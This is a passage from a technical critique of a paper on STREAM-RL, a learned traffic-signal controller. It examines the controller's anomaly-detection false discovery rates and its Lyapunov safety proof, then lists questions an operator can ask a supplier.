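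The gap also matters in practice if the calibration data are clean. The discarded scores are then simply the highest 2 per cent of normal scores, and a new normal cell has a 2 per cent chance of scoring above everything that remains. It then gets the smallest possible p-value. In a step without incidents, this happens to 293 × 0.02, or about 6, cells. If the calibration set is large enough for a lone alarm, every one of these cells raises a false alarm. Assuming independent cells, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

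1 − 0.98²⁹³ ≈ 99.7%

In a step without incidents, this is also the FDR, compared with a target of 5 per cent.

In the test with injected anomalies, 5 per cent of cells were abnormal, or about 15 per step, and the detector found 72 per cent of them. With clean calibration data, about 35 per cent of its alarms would have been false, compared with the reported 4.1 per cent. The reported figure would make sense if about 2 per cent of the calibration scores came from real incidents and trimming removed exactly those. But the paper treats 2 per cent as a level anomalies rarely exceed, so trimming would usually remove normal scores too.

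#### Reported figures that do not fit together

The paper's test of trimming gives another reason for doubt. Removing high calibration scores lowers almost every p-value, so more trimming should produce more alarms, both true and false. But when the trimmed share rose from 0 to 10 per cent, the reported FDR fell from 5.8 to 3.6 per cent and the share of anomalies found fell from 75 to 61 per cent. The program may calculate its p-values differently from the published formula.

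An FDR of 4.1 per cent is also surprisingly high for this procedure. With 293 cells, Benjamini–Yekutieli at 5 per cent is the same as Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.8 per cent, so valid and roughly independent p-values would give a measured FDR near 0.8 per cent. The paper attributes the failure of Benjamini–Hochberg to dependence between cells, but p-values that are too small could equally explain it. One possible cause of such p-values is the order of steps in the published algorithm, which appears to train the normalising flow on the calibration data it then scores. That would make the calibration scores too low.

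The results also include a precision of 0.86, which means that 14 per cent of alarms were false. Steps without alarms could explain the lower FDR, but with about 15 anomalies injected in each step, few steps should have no alarms. For the four detectors without conformal p-values, the reported FDR is exactly 1 minus the precision. STREAM-RL's figure would be 14 per cent on that measure, so the paper's comparison seems to mix two measures.

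The test on real incidents avoids artificial anomalies but is small. The detector found 17 of 23 documented incidents in Beijing, including 10 of 12 accidents. An alarm counted as correct if it was close enough to a documented event and within 15 minutes of it, yet the median detection came 34.5 minutes after the event began. These figures are compatible only if the 15 minutes can be counted from any point during the event, not just its start. Because nearly all steps had no incident, an FDR of 3.8 per cent means three or four of a day's 96 steps could have false alarms. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee applies to each step separately.

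### The Lyapunov proof

In the controller's proof, L is the learned Lyapunov function, s the current state and s′ the next state that the world model predicts. The quantity d(s) is the total amount by which the state exceeds the limits. An action is acceptable if:

L(s′) − L(s) ≤ −κ · d(s) + δ

The constant κ sets how fast L must fall when a limit is broken, and the slack δ allows small rises. The theorem states that the expected violation is at most δ/κ in the long run if the world model's relative error is below:

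ε* = (δ + κ · d̄) / (K · (1 + J))

Here d̄ is the average violation. K limits how fast L can change as the state changes, and J does the same for the world model's prediction. With K = 2.41 and J = 1.23, Chandra and colleagues calculate a threshold of 0.089. The measured error was 0.074, so they conclude that the condition holds.

#### An average in place of a maximum

The 0.074 error is an average over recorded transitions, but the proof uses it as a limit on the error in every state. If the error were 0.05 in 97 per cent of states and 0.85 in the rest, the average would still be 0.074. Those 3 per cent could be the most congested states, where the limits matter most.

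The published algorithm also measures the model error before it trains the final controller, so controller-induced shift can make that measurement out of date. A later check remeasures the average violation under the new controller, but the description includes no step for remeasuring the model error.

#### Missing and substituted quantities

The derivation requires the real traffic's J, which is unknown, so the paper substitutes the world model's J. With the published figures, the condition fails if the real J exceeds about 1.68. A world model that underestimates how quickly a queue grows behind a blocked lane would underestimate J and make the threshold too loose.

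The derivation in the appendix also divides the threshold by the average length of the state vector, a factor the headline formula omits. The condition therefore holds only if this average is below 0.089/0.074, or 1.20. But the state includes a p-value for each junction, and valid p-values average about one half in normal traffic. The sixteen p-values alone would give the vector a length of about 2 and reduce the threshold to 0.045, well below the measured error. The condition could still hold if the program rescales the state, but the paper does not describe any rescaling.

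The reported K of 2.41 can be correct only within a bounded range of states, which the paper does not give, because L contains the squared distance from an uncongested state and the slope of a squared distance grows without limit. J is meant to be a product of factors that training keeps at or below 1, yet its reported value is 1.23. Chandra and colleagues do say that their limits come from the training procedure, not formal verification.

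#### A sign error and a possible repair

Even if all these quantities were right, the conclusion would not follow, because the proof puts δ on the wrong side of an inequality. For L to fall while a limit is broken, δ plus the effect of the model error must be less than κ · d. The proof instead requires the effect of the error to be less than κ · d̄ + δ. Under that condition, L can rise by as much as 2δ per step on average, and nothing bounds the violation.

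A weaker theorem can replace it. Let e be the largest average rise in L per step that the model error can cause. Since L is never negative, it cannot fall indefinitely, and adding up the condition over many steps gives:

long-run average violation ≤ (δ + e) / κ

The model error then increases the bound and no longer has to meet a threshold. To use this version, a supplier would have to establish e for the finished controller and publish δ and κ. The paper reports neither δ nor κ, so a reader cannot calculate even the bound it claims.

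Every action would also have to meet the condition. When the controller's proposed action fails the check, the published algorithm adjusts it for a fixed number of rounds and then uses the result without checking it again. It has no fallback controller if the adjustment fails.

In the tests, L fell in 92.3 per cent of steps. Lyapunov's theorem would not allow the other 7.7 per cent, but the weaker condition here permits some rises, so those steps alone do not show that it was violated. To test the condition, the paper would have to report how often the real change in L exceeded −κ · d + δ.

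#### What a bound on expected violation allows

Even if the theorem were correct and limited the expected violation to 1 vehicle, the average queue could exceed its limit by 100 vehicles in one step out of every hundred. The formula for d also adds vehicles to seconds, so an extra second of waiting counts as much as an extra vehicle in the average queue.

This weakness is common in safe reinforcement learning. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that bounds on expected cost often miss rare catastrophic events, and proposes a certificate based on the distribution of costs. *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents* (Katz, Braimah and colleagues, 2026) adds a warning system to an existing controller and limits the rate of failures that occur without a warning a chosen time in advance. This bound is more directly useful to an operator. The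 failures can still happen, but a fallback controller or an engineer has time to act before most of them.

### What the control experiments do show

The best evidence for STREAM-RL is an ablation, a test in which the authors removed or weakened one part and left the rest unchanged.

| Lyapunov condition | Episodes without a violation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 16.2 |
| Small penalty in training | 85.3% | 15.8 |
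| Larger penalty in training | 91.2% | 15.4 |
| Enforced on actions | 95.2% | 15.1 |

The share of episodes with a violation fell from 28.6 to 4.8 per cent, while the reward fell by only 7 per cent. Safety improved at each step as the condition became stricter, so the condition probably caused the improvement. The condition is not a valid certificate, but it works well as a training aid and a filter on actions in this simulator.

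In the other ablations, removing the forecaster's uncertainty from the controller's state reduced the share of episodes without violations from 95.2 to 88.0 per cent. Replacing Benjamini–Yekutieli with Benjamini–Hochberg reduced it only to 94.8 per cent, a change well within the margin of error of 2.1 points, so the controller gained little from stricter control of false alarms.

STREAM-RL also did better than its competitors. The best other learned controller completed 86 per cent of episodes without a violation, and max-pressure, a conventional rule that responds to queues, completed 72 per cent. These averages come from ten training runs per method, but the paper does not give the number of episodes, so an operator cannot apply the 3/n rule or similar calculations. The column for violations per episode adds no information, because for all seven controllers it equals the share of episodes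 with a violation, as if congestion never broke a limit twice in one episode.

On a small simulated network, about one episode in 21 still broke a limit. The coverage and FDR figures come from recorded taxi trips, which cannot change when the signals do, so the experiments do not test whether the forecaster and detector stay calibrated once the controller is running. No theorem in the paper connects the three components, and the Lyapunov theorem uses neither the coverage nor the FDR, although Chandra and colleagues describe their guarantees as "end-to-end".

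### Questions for a supplier

An operator can put these questions to the supplier of any learned component before relying on a claimed guarantee:

1. Which figures did you prove, and which did you measure?
2. Does the theorem cover the exact procedure that runs, including every step that cleans data or corrects outputs? Ask the supplier to go through the program and the proof side by side.
3. What is the bound when you insert your own numbers? The answer should be a single figure with a unit and no unspecified constants. A coverage floor below zero or an error limit above 100 per cent guarantees nothing.
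4. How many calibration scores do you have, and how many independent ones are they worth? For a detector, also ask for the smallest possible p-value and the threshold for a lone alarm.
5. Where the proof needs a limit on an error, did you measure the maximum or the average? Ask for the largest error found and the conditions in which it occurred.
6. Which controller was running when you collected the data? If it was not the one for sale, ask for new measurements with the final version.
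7. What does the system do when it finds no action that passes its safety check? There should be a tested fallback, with a time limit for switching to it.
8. What counts as a miss, a false alarm or a violation? The definition should match the physical hazard, and the supplier should report the worst cases as well as the average.
9. Can our engineers recalculate the results from your logs and run the program on our own data? If the supplier refuses, the operator should treat the guarantee as unproven.
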